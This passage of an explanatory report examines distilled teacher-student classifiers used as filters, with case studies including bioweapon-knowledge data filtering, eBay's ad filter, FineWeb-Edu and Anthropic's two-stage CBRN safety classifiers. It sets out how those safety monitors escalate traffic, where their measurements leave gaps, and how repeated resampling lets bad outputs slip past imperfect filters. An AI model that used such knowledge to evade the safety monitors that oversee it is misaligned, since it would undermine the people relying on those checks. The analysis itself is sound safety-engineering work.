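A shared escalation budget also breaks independence, because each call leaves fewer for later documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, handle this in a system that decides which training updates to accept, escalate or discard. They fix every candidate rule in advance, run each one over the whole sequence, and only then look at the correct labels. Their bound allows for dependence between decisions, but it is wide, with a margin of about 6 percentage points for 20 candidate rules, 1,000 items and a failure probability of 5%.

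The student and the list of cut-offs must also stay fixed once the team has seen the labels. If the team retrains the student after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same sample, the limit no longer holds. If the labels come from the teacher, the limit applies only to disagreement with the teacher.

Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only on average across documents. A filter could miss every document of one unwanted kind and still satisfy a 1% limit if those documents make up 0.5% of what it passes.

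Drawing a fresh sample for each new batch deals with gradual change, but each repeated test adds a chance of a false guarantee. A team that tests monthly, with a 5% failure probability per test, has up to a 46% chance of at least one false guarantee in a year if the samples are independent. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the team would have to divide that 5% among the twelve tests, as Hu and colleagues do across the stages of their system. Each clean sample would then need about 550 documents instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

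## What have such filters done in real pipelines?

Teams that run distilled filters usually report how the filter affected the final product, for example that a language model knew less about a dangerous subject or that complaints fell. They less often report how many of the filter's individual decisions were right.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* aimed to produce an open language model that lacks knowledge related to biological weapons. It tested for that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in, and filtered out documents on the same subjects.

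Most of the labels came from the benchmark's makers, who had sorted scientific papers into sensitive and acceptable. A student trained only on papers might have failed on web pages, so the team had a small language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, judge about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged.

| Training documents | Should be removed | Acceptable |
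|---|---|---|
| Documents sorted by the benchmark's makers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The teacher supplied 30% of the 198,184 labels but only about 10% of the positives, so most of the student's examples of what to remove came from scientific papers and imitations of other formats.

The student is the large version of ModernBERT, which can process about 8,000 tokens at once. It scores longer documents in parts and flags the whole document if any part scores above the cut-off. This makes false flags more likely for long documents. If each part of an acceptable document independently had a 5% chance of a false flag, a document in four parts would have a 19% chance.

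The language model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages in the main phase, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific text in the final phase. The keyword list flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. In one version of the pipeline, the team deleted every flagged document in the main phase and used the classifier to review flagged documents only in the final phase. In another, the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both phases.

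The team chose a cut-off of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the final-phase documents, and they preferred removing too much to missing something. This cut-off flagged 4.96% of those documents, or 53% of the ones the list passed on. A cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged 2.02%, or 22% of those passed on.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flagged 11% of the main-phase web pages that the list passed to it. Llama had answered "yes" for 11% of the web pages it judged, so at that cut-off the classifier flags about as many pages as Llama would, though not necessarily the same ones. If a cut-off of 0.5 also flags roughly the right number in the final phase, at most about 40% of what the lower cut-off removed there needed removing.

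*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some support for such a low cut-off. Flipping labels at random made filtering substantially worse, but even a poor classifier could become a good filter if the cut-off was low enough to reach very high recall and the language model being trained was larger. The paper's document classifier was trained on Claude Sonnet 4's labels and had an F1 of 0.94 on test documents, presumably also measured against Claude's labels.

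*Deep Ignorance* compares language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differ in how their training data was filtered. The two middle columns show accuracy on the sensitive questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Filtering | Sensitive, options shown | Sensitive, no options shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
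| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone, then list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The keyword list alone accounts for nearly all of the lost knowledge. Adding the classifier, which spares harmless documents that the list catches, slightly improved general ability and left the language models with almost as little knowledge of the sensitive material. This is decent evidence that the classifier worked as intended, though weaker than it looks, because the table has only one model per setting and most of the gain in general ability came from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using the classifier in both phases raised accuracy only from 43.2% to 43.9%.

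The filtered models also resisted relearning the material when trained further on about 300 million tokens of it, for up to 10,000 steps. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

Filtering took 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model. About half of that went into rewriting papers. Running the student over roughly 43 million documents took 0.25% of the training computation, and having Llama judge its 75,000 pages took 0.14%. At that rate, having Llama judge all 43 million documents would have taken about 80% as much computation as training the language model.

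The paper's description of the classifier gives no precision or recall, although the team had set aside 30,330 labeled documents for testing. The paper does give both for the keyword list, which caught 98.0% of the sensitive papers and rewritten papers in the test set, with a precision of 58%. After the team added the pages that Llama had judged, recall rose to 98.2% and precision fell to 44%. Both changed because Llama had judged only pages that the list had already caught, so the list caught all of the added pages, sensitive or not. The test therefore doesn't measure how many sensitive web pages the list misses.

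The team also released a language model trained on data filtered with the 0.5 cut-off but left it out of the main experiments, so it is unclear how much further the extra deletions reduced the model's knowledge of the removed material.

*DETER* (2026), a more recent filtering study, uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models with up to about a billion parameters. It has a related gap, because the classifier that selects medical documents for removal also defines some of the test sets. A kind of document that the classifier overlooks could therefore be missing from both the removed documents and those test sets. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it did not vary the classifier's quality to see how much errors matter.

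### eBay's advertising filter

eBay suggests search phrases to sellers, who can pay to have an item appear when a buyer searches for one of them. A filter removes the irrelevant suggestions. Dey, Wu and Li (2025), in *To Judge or not to Judge*, explain how the company came to train this filter on a language model's verdicts. They count a relevant phrase as the positive, but here the positive is an irrelevant phrase, the kind to remove.

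Clicks can supply some relevance labels without manual annotation. If many buyers search for a phrase and click on an item, the phrase is probably relevant to it. But a lack of clicks is weak evidence that the phrase is irrelevant, because buyers rarely see items far down the results page.

Clicks also come from a biased selection of phrases. eBay's search engine applies its own relevance filter before an item can appear as an advertisement, so the click records contain only pairs of items and phrases that passed. The advertising system proposes many pairs that the search engine would reject, and a student trained on clicks has no examples of them. The training data had therefore passed through a filter that the student's inputs had not, which is the reverse of the usual mistake with a first stage.

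A model trained on clicks failed eBay's internal tests. An earlier BERT model, trained on 80,000 combinations that people had judged, reached production, but sellers complained about irrelevant phrases. eBay has more than 100,000 product categories, so many of them had almost no examples in the training data. The new filter had to beat a small cross-encoder filter trained on the search engine's relevance scores.

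The new teacher was Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, which gave yes-or-no verdicts on 50 million combinations. The student is a two-layer BERT model that processes the phrase and the item's category and title together. A daily update of 7 billion combinations takes around an hour and a half on about 4,000 processor cores. Dey and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities of Mixtral's "yes" and "no", and these did much worse. This is some evidence against soft labels, although the team also changed the loss function.

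The student runs between the system that proposes phrases and the one that ranks them for the seller. The search engine's own filter comes later, so it can stop irrelevant phrases that the student passes but can't bring back relevant ones that the student removed.

For every candidate student, the team chose the cut-off that kept 95% of the clicks in the search records. This fixes the false positive rate at 5%, measured on phrases known to be relevant and weighted by how often buyers click. It requires no examples of irrelevant phrases, which clicks couldn't supply. The team then compared how many suggestions each student removed and how sales changed. The figures are changes relative to the old filter.

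| Training labels | Phrases suggested | Sales | Share accepted by the search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral's verdicts | −68% | +10% | +97% |
| Mixtral's verdicts, plus clicks as "relevant" | −55% | −23% | +100% |
| Clicks as "relevant", low search scores as "irrelevant" | −26% | −60% | +82% |
| Verdicts of a Mixtral fine-tuned on human labels | +7% | −20% | +56% |

The student trained on Mixtral's verdicts alone removed the most phrases and was the only one that didn't lose sales. eBay put it into production and compared it with the old filter for two weeks. Sellers received 15% fewer phrases and adopted a 4% higher share of them. Clicks, sales and revenue didn't change significantly, so the phrases it removed had apparently contributed very little.

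There is much less evidence that the filter agrees with people. Mixtral labeled 90% of the combinations that buyers had clicked on as relevant, but a model that labeled everything relevant would score 100%. Mixtral's kappa against human labels was only 0.258. Even this figure leaves out difficult cases, because the team kept a human label only when all three annotators agreed.

Fine-tuning Mixtral on the human labels raised its kappa to 0.724. But the student trained on the fine-tuned model's verdicts also lost sales, and it was the only student that suggested more phrases than the old filter. Dey and colleagues think the human labels were partly to blame. Annotators saw a photograph of each item, while the student received only text. If a phone is yellow in the photograph but the title doesn't mention the color, an annotator will accept "yellow iphone" and reject "red iphone", but nothing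 in the student's input explains the difference. Annotators had also used a four-point scale, which the team later reduced to two points.

A teacher can therefore agree more closely with people and still produce a worse student, if its verdicts depend on information that the student doesn't receive. The student may also have fit its teacher's verdicts poorly. In one case, both versions of Mixtral accepted a phrase for a laptop charger, but the student of the fine-tuned version rejected it. When a student gives relevant phrases bad scores, keeping 95% of the clicks requires a more lenient cut-off, which lets more irrelevant phrases through.

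The team did not test any student against the human labels. The closest substitute is a survey of sellers, in which the share dissatisfied with the relevance of suggestions fell from 6% to 3% in the quarter after launch. The drop is consistent with a better filter, but the survey had no comparison group.

*LLMDistill4Ads* (Dey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up project, relied even more heavily on the teacher. The team trained a cross-encoder on 50 million of Mixtral's judgments and reported an F1 of 96% on 7.5 million other combinations. The reference labels appear to be Mixtral's own, in which case the F1 measures fidelity to Mixtral. The team then used the cross-encoder's scores to train a bi-encoder that proposes phrases, and had Mixtral judge the proposals. An error that Mixtral makes consistently could pass through all of these steps without lowering any of the evaluation scores.

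### FineWeb-Edu and its successors

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from 2024, made this kind of filter popular for language-model training data. Its teacher, Llama 3 70B, rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The student is a small head on a frozen 110-million-parameter encoder that can process at most 512 tokens at a time. The filter runs after rules that remove badly formatted text and duplicates, and it removes every page that scores below 3. It keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens it receives, deleting more than 90% of them.

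*The FineWeb Datasets* reports an F1 of 82% at that cut-off, with Llama's ratings as the reference, so this score too measures fidelity. It treats the pages to keep as the positive class. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages should be kept, and the student keeps 82 of them along with 18 others. Precision and recall are both 82%, and so is F1. The student removes the other 900 pages, 882 of them correctly, so its F1 is 98% if removal is the positive class. Comparing the 82% with the F1 of a filter that removes a small minority would therefore be misleading.

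The FineWeb team judged its filtering choices mainly by their effect on language models. For most comparisons, it trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and gave them the same tests. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on questions that require knowledge and reasoning. This directly tests what the team wanted from the data, but it doesn't show whether the classifier selects educational pages or pages with some other property that helps on the tests.

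Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, looked for one such property. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change the presentation but not the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's student and two students from Nemotron-CC, a later dataset built by combining several classifiers. The Nemotron-CC students use the same encoder as FineWeb-Edu's but were trained on other teachers' ratings.

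| Student | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, with Mixtral as teacher | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, with Nemotron-4 as teacher | 1.18 | 1.59 |

With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents failed in their original form but passed after rewriting, which is a large change for a filter that keeps about 9% of its input. Combining students of different teachers can cancel errors that only one student makes, but all three of these students gave higher scores to the encyclopedic style, so combining them would not remove that bias.

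Part of the preference may come from the teacher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz selected 100 documents whose scores changed most after rewriting and had people rate them by the same criteria as the language model. The human ratings were 0.77 points lower on average, though the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. Rewriting may also have made some texts clearer, which would partly justify their higher scores.

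Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (earlier titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), studied a related filter that has no teacher model. Its classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, and the filter keeps the web pages that look most like the good set. As they made the filter stricter, language models trained on the pages it kept generally improved on a test of school science questions. But with most of the good sets they tried, the models eventually got worse at predicting the good documents themselves, and some ended up worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

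The explanation is in what the classifier's score measures. If the training set contains equal numbers of good and ordinary documents, the ideal score for a type of document is

*g* / (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is how common the type is in the good set and *w* how common it is on the web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The articles score 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 and the exercises 0.01 / 0.011 = 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the exercises, although the good set contains ten times as many articles. The filter selects whatever is least like ordinary web text, which often happens to help on tests.

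FineWeb-Edu's student learned from ratings, so this formula doesn't describe its scores. The result still weakens the common inference that a filter recognizes the quality it's named after if its selection improves a model's test results. The improvement shows only that the selection is useful for training. That may not matter much for FineWeb-Edu, since its users want better language models. It matters more when a team needs the labels themselves to be right, for example to remove a particular kind of document.

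### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A classifier that takes little compute escalates conversations to one that takes more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this system.

In the earlier version, the first classifier is a language model that uses about a third as much compute as the second, which is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The team trained both on conversations that a language model generated from written rules about what is allowed. They set the first classifier's cut-off low enough to catch the vast majority of known harmful examples. About 10% of all traffic scores above that cut-off, and the second classifier checks only that traffic.

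A single classifier that refused 10% of conversations would be unusable, but here a false alarm only leads to one more check. If checking every conversation with the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the first stage uses about 0.33 and the second about 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, so reducing its compute saves more than escalating fewer conversations.

The later version replaces the first classifier with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already computes internally while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation. In the team's experiments, it was a student trained on soft labels from a larger classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. Hard labels from the artificial data worked about as well.

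The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those conversations, the system bases its final decision on both the probe's raw output, weighted 0.55, and the second classifier's, weighted 0.45.

| System | Computing cost | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on every conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
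| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-classifier system uses 5.4 times less computation than running the single classifier on everything. The team attributes a factor of 3 to the updated second classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design. Anthropic puts the final system's computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first system it published.

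The last flag rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Of every million queries, the probe would have escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused 500 of those. Over 99% of the escalated queries would therefore have passed.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in its first published system. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's own version of the previous generation, which was at 0.073%. The final system also flags more than the two-classifier system did.

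The company's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% even if every flag was wrong. Precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the production figures don't include how many of the 500 flags were correct. They also omit how many harmful conversations were among the 94.5% that the probe never escalated.

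### Routing police records

Andrews describes a student classifier that finds notices of investigation in police records for a project of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). It too selects pages for more resource-intensive examination, and its positive class is again the pages the project wants to find.

Andrews compared both teachers' labels with human judgments. GPT-4o-mini's proposed labels were right on about 88% of the reviewed pages, wrong on 7% and ambiguous on 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed the proposals, agreed with people on 91.5% of the pages where both gave a clear answer. When it disagreed with them on borderline pages, such as orders to hand in equipment, it leaned toward calling the page a notice by a factor of about three. The team left this bias in the training labels, so a student model can learn it.

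The student's main difficulty was telling these notices from letters to witnesses, which use almost the same words and layout. Sentence vectors from an encoder didn't capture the difference well, and word counts did better in every configuration. The team added five hand-made features, such as whether "you" appears near "subject" or near "witness". In the finished student, the phrase "you are the subject" has about five times the weight of an average feature. When a narrow question depends on a few words, a person who knows the documents can add features for distinctions that a general-purpose encoder misses.

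Andrews suggests a cut-off of 0.52 for a queue of pages that people will read. That cut-off gave 92% recall and 75% precision on the gold labels. The stricter cut-off of 0.63 is for automatic extraction by a language model, where every page costs money, and the looser 0.42 is for a complete research dataset.

Averaging the student with a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, improved results in cross-validation, where Claude had supplied many of the test labels. The improvement disappeared on the pages with gold labels, which people had checked. Andrews concludes that the combination had learned the teacher's quirks. A team that tested only against the teacher's labels would have chosen the more complicated model for no benefit.

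The scores are not probabilities, since a page that scored 0.44 was a notice only about one time in five. This seems to be because the training weights gave notices the same total weight as all other pages, while the published results imply that only 109 of the 462 gold pages were notices. A score of 0.44 corresponds to odds of 0.79, and correcting for prevalence gives 0.79 × 109/353 = 0.24, or a probability of 20%.

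No one has measured how the student performs on the whole collection. The team sought out likely notices to label, so notices make up 24% of the gold set but surely a far smaller share of the 2.8 million pages. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the student wrongly flagged 10.8% of the gold pages that weren't notices, and its precision on the gold set was 73%. If 1% of the whole collection were notices and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 8%. The real figure is probably higher, since most ordinary pages are easier to reject than the look-alikes in the gold set. Reading 300 random pages from those above the cut-off would give the precision to within about six percentage points.

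## What happens when the inputs change or adapt to the filter?

Andrews's student model searched 2.8 million pages, where notices were surely much rarer than in its gold set. This is an example of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the items used to train or test a filter and the items it processes in use. Some shifts leave the student's ranking intact and others make the ranking useless, so the right fix depends on what has changed.

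### Four changes to the running example

Suppose again that the filter receives 50,000 documents, 19% of them positive, and has 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate. It flags 16,650 documents, and 8,550 of them are positive, so its precision is 51%.

If only the prevalence changes, from 19% to 5%, the filter still catches 90% of the positives and flags 20% of the acceptable documents, and its AUROC stays the same. But precision falls to 19%, and the scores now overstate the chance that a document is positive. The team can estimate the new prevalence from the share of documents the filter flags, which falls from 33.3% to 23.5%, and then use it to correct the scores. Neither step needs new labels. Correcting the scores doesn't restore precision, however. To do that, the team has to raise the cut-off and accept lower recall.

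When a collection of web pages starts to include a new kind of item, such as podcast transcripts, a student that never trained on that kind may rank it badly. AUROC, precision and calibration can all get worse, and the team can't measure by how much using its old gold labels. If only the mix of familiar kinds changes, the team can calculate the new overall false positive rate from labels it already has. Suppose the student's false positive rate is 5% on lectures and 30% on news reports. If news reports grow from 10% to 40% of the acceptable documents, and lectures make up the rest, the overall rate rises from 7.5% to 15%.

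A new rule changes which documents count as positive. For example, the team might decide to allow news reports to quote dangerous advice. If 1,000 of the 8,550 correct flags were on such reports, precision drops from 51% to 45%, even though the documents and their scores haven't changed. The scores of those reports are now far too high, which hurts calibration and usually AUROC. The team has to rewrite the question for the teacher, collect new verdicts, and reread its gold documents under the new rule.

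Changing the first stage usually changes both the kinds of documents the filter receives and the prevalence. If the team removes words from its keyword list, the filter receives a subset of the documents it received before. The team can run the shorter list over its gold set, keep the documents that the list still passes, and repeat its measurements without new labels. If the team adds words, the filter also receives documents that the gold set doesn't represent, and the team needs new labels to measure the filter's performance on them.

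| Change | AUROC | Precision | Calibration | Repair without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prevalence | Same | Changes | Gets worse | Yes for calibration; precision costs recall |
| New kinds of item | Can fall | Can fall | Can get worse | Only if the kinds are familiar and their mix changed |
| New rule | Usually falls | Changes | Gets worse | No |
| Changed first stage | Can change | Can change | Can get worse | Only if the filter now receives a subset of the old documents |

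A cut-off can fail on new kinds of items even when the classifier still ranks them well. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that had a high AUROC but, at a usable cut-off, labeled most of the human-written text from unfamiliar domains as machine-written. Training on several collections at once did not fully solve the problem.

For example, the bell-curve filter with an AUROC of 0.95 has a 1% false positive rate when its cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of acceptable documents. If every document from a new domain scores 2.5 standard deviations higher than it would have in the old one, AUROC within the new domain is still 0.95, but the filter flags 57% of the acceptable documents there. In this case, a few hundred acceptable documents from the new domain are enough to set a new cut-off there without retraining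 the student.

The ranking often suffers too. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), models trained on one domain were consistently less accurate on others in WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. It adds that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well but can abruptly get worse when the text switches to another language or highly specialized jargon. An input's length can matter as much as its subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes of a language model's internal activations, like the one Anthropic uses, struggled with very long inputs and many-turn conversations.

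### Why a student can fail where its teacher succeeds

Training rewards a student for using any feature that predicts the teacher's verdicts, even one that is irrelevant to the question. Suppose the teacher flagged 19% of the documents, and numbered steps appear in 95% of those and 2% of the rest. A student that only checks for numbered steps would agree with the teacher on 97% of the documents, and would do equally well on a held-out set from the same source. If recipes with numbered steps later start to arrive, the student will flag them all, even if the teacher would not.

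The teacher is less likely to make this mistake because it is given the question in words with each document, and it learned what those words mean from a far wider range of text. The student has only the labeled sample. If numbered steps and dangerous instructions nearly always occur together there, the student can reach nearly the same loss by learning to detect either one.

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) measured how well distilled students perform on unfamiliar data. One student was a small DeBERTa encoder and the other was a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. Each learned from a somewhat larger model of the same family and from the dataset's correct labels. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the second task, the students were trained on the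 MNLI dataset and then tested on two others. SNLI contains similar questions about image captions. HANS tests whether a model uses the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer".

| Test | Encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 82.0% | 81.9% |
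| SNLI | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| HANS | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| Film reviews (familiar) | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Yelp business reviews | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Product reviews | 87.3% | 74.6% |

Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so both students had learned almost nothing that helped once the shortcut stopped working. The encoder's review classifier held up much better, presumably because words like "wonderful" mean the same thing in restaurant and film reviews. A shift therefore does less harm when the student's cues still work in the new setting.

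The study is weaker evidence on whether students inherit robustness from their teachers. Kannangara and Dutta write that the gap between teacher and student grows on unfamiliar data, but their tables don't include the teachers' scores on that data. The teachers also had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same datasets as the students, so they may have learned the same shortcuts. The results may not apply to a large model that works from a written question.

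A partial remedy is to vary the cues. Kannangara and Dutta had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each training example in several ways that kept the correct answer the same, for instance with fewer shared words. Distilling on the rewritten examples raised the encoder's accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 61.0%. The paper's proposed method, which also gives more weight to examples where the teacher's answer stayed the same across versions, reached 61.5%, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs. Some of the gain may come from having several times as many examples, since increasing the number of original examples from 5,000 to 50,000 also raised accuracy on HANS, from 52% to 68%. On a third task, finding answers in a passage, rewriting raised the encoder's F1 from 28 to 52 on one unfamiliar test but lowered it from 71 to 51 on the familiar one.

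*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. The student is a small network that looks for wrong steps in a language model's reasoning, using the model's internal activations. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when it was trained and tested on the same model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. A value below 0.5 means that it mostly rated correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. The teacher stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 on every model, but it used the correct labels of the test items to compute its features, so the comparison is unfair. Different language models encode the same content in different activations, which probably explains most of the student's failure. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would have to retrain its linear probe for each new version of Claude.

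### Repairing a student with fresh verdicts

If the teacher still judges the new items accurately, its judgments can be used to correct the student. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this on three collections of social-media posts labeled for hate speech. They trained BERT on human labels from one collection and applied it to another, covering all six ordered pairs. They prompted the teacher, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about each post in ten different wordings, averaged the probabilities, and kept only the posts whose average was at least 85% for either label.

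| Classifier | Average AUROC on the new collection |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the old collection | 0.672 |
| The same BERT, retrained on its own confident answers | 0.647 |
| The same BERT, retrained on Llama's confident verdicts | 0.861 |
| Llama itself | 0.874 |

The retrained student nearly matched its teacher without any human labels from the new collection. Retraining BERT on its own answers made it worse, as expected if those answers were based on cues that no longer work.

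Adding up to 2,000 human labels to Llama's verdicts improved the results further. The best combinations averaged 0.914, though the team chose the best one for each pair of collections by its test results. It took between 200 and 800 human labels to beat the best method that used none. In most of the six transfers, 2,000 human labels without Llama's verdicts did not beat that method.

The three collections also define hate speech differently, so the kinds of posts BERT had to classify and the rule for classifying them changed at the same time. This may be why human labels were still worth buying. Llama's judgments follow the wording of the prompt, while the human labels show what each collection's annotators counted as hate speech.

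*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) also found large models steadier than surface measurements, in a competition with test data designed to differ from the training data. Two large language models, combined by agreement, had an F1 of 0.85, versus 0.69 for a classifier built on 30 measured text features. According to the paper, validation on data like the training data can be "actively misleading" in such cases.

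### Moving a cut-off to a new task

Balaji also tested what happens to a guarantee when the items in use no longer resemble the labeled sample. Balaji set the cut-offs for accepting a model's solutions using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then applied the same scorers and cut-offs to the same models' answers on four other benchmarks. The scorers were logistic regressions on features such as token probabilities or internal activations, not distilled encoders, but a fixed cut-off on a student's scores has the same problem.

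For each model, the limit on the share of wrong answers among accepted ones was the model's own error rate on GSM8K, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B. These are the results with the scorer that used internal activations.

| Benchmark | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 7% | 6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic puzzles) | 19% | 17% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 15% |
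| StrategyQA | 33% | 29% |

The error rate stayed within the 16% limit on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, slightly exceeded it on the logic puzzles, and far exceeded it on StrategyQA. But the ARC-Challenge result is weak evidence that the scorer works, because accepting every answer would also have kept the error rate under 16%.

The same pattern appears across all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and scorer. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of them, all among the 45 in which the model's overall error rate on the new benchmark was above the limit. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the error rate among all answers, so the scorers had lost nearly all their value on the new tasks.

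Recalibrating a filter with labels from a new task can bring its error rate back under the chosen limit. Hu and colleagues tested this with a system that screens training updates, where at most 8% of the admitted updates were supposed to be harmful. When they moved the system from GSM8K to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, and kept the old settings, 10.7% of the admitted updates were harmful. Recalibrating on SVAMP lowered this to 7.4%.

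### Resampling until something passes

Inputs can also change because of the filter. When a filter rejects the output of a generator, such as a language model that writes answers or training examples, the generator often produces another. The filter's errors then partly determine which outputs eventually pass.

Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs are good, and the filter passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. (With bad outputs as the positive class, the filter has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate.) Of all outputs, 18% are good and pass, and 8% are bad and pass, so 18/26, or 69%, of the outputs that pass are good. More attempts make it more likely that at least one output passes, but they don't change this share.

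Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If an output is good and passes with probability *a*, and passes at all with probability *s*, then the chance of ending up with a good output after at most *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

| Attempts allowed | Something passes | A good output is the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 54% |
| 10 | 95% | 66% |
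| 20 | 99.8% | 69% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out this ceiling in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) for programs that must pass a set of tests. When the tests miss some bugs, resampling can improve results only up to a limit, and the best number of attempts is often small.

The ceiling is lower still when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the generator gets 40% of its attempts right on half of the questions and none right on the other half, so that on average 20% of its outputs are still good. With unlimited attempts, 86% of the final answers to the easier questions are good, but every final answer to the hard ones is bad, because sooner or later a bad one passes. Overall, 43% of final answers are good, compared with 69% when all questions are equally hard. If the filter has rejected ten answers to a question, only about 4% of the answers that pass on the next attempt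 would be good, so it is better to stop after a few attempts and leave the question unanswered.

Difficulty varies this much in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B succeeds in 27% of its attempts, on average, at problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

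Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help. On another set of MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad outputs by a larger factor than that of good ones. Suppose each judge accepts any good output with probability 0.9, any of a convincing fifth of the bad outputs with probability 0.8, and no other bad outputs. With one judge, 58% of the accepted outputs are good. A majority of very many judges accepts all the good outputs but also the whole convincing fifth, so the share of good ones falls to 56%. Real judges met Iyengar's condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

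A filter can also become less reliable when the generator improves. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the checks passed a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models had written them. For checks that give a score, Iyengar attributes this to how the cut-off was calibrated, so setting a new cut-off for each generator may be enough.

### Choosing the output that looks best

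Many systems use *best-of-n* selection, generating *n* outputs and keeping the one the filter scores as least likely to be bad. This can beat simple resampling, but only when the most extreme scores are reliable.

Suppose a filter ranks outputs correctly, except that 2 in 1,000 are bad outputs that it scores above every good one. Its AUROC is 0.9975. If 20% of outputs are good and we choose the highest-scoring of *n* outputs, the chosen output is good when the *n* outputs include at least one good output and none of these exceptions. The probability of this is 0.998^*n* − 0.798^*n*.

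| Outputs to choose from | Chosen output is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

Selection helps a great deal at first. But 1,000 outputs usually include one of the rare exceptions, and the filter picks an exception whenever one is present. An ordinary test set could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 300 outputs has about a 55% chance of containing no exceptions. Iyengar proves more generally that as *n* grows, the share of selected outputs that are good approaches the share of good outputs among those with the best possible score, whatever the filter's average performance.

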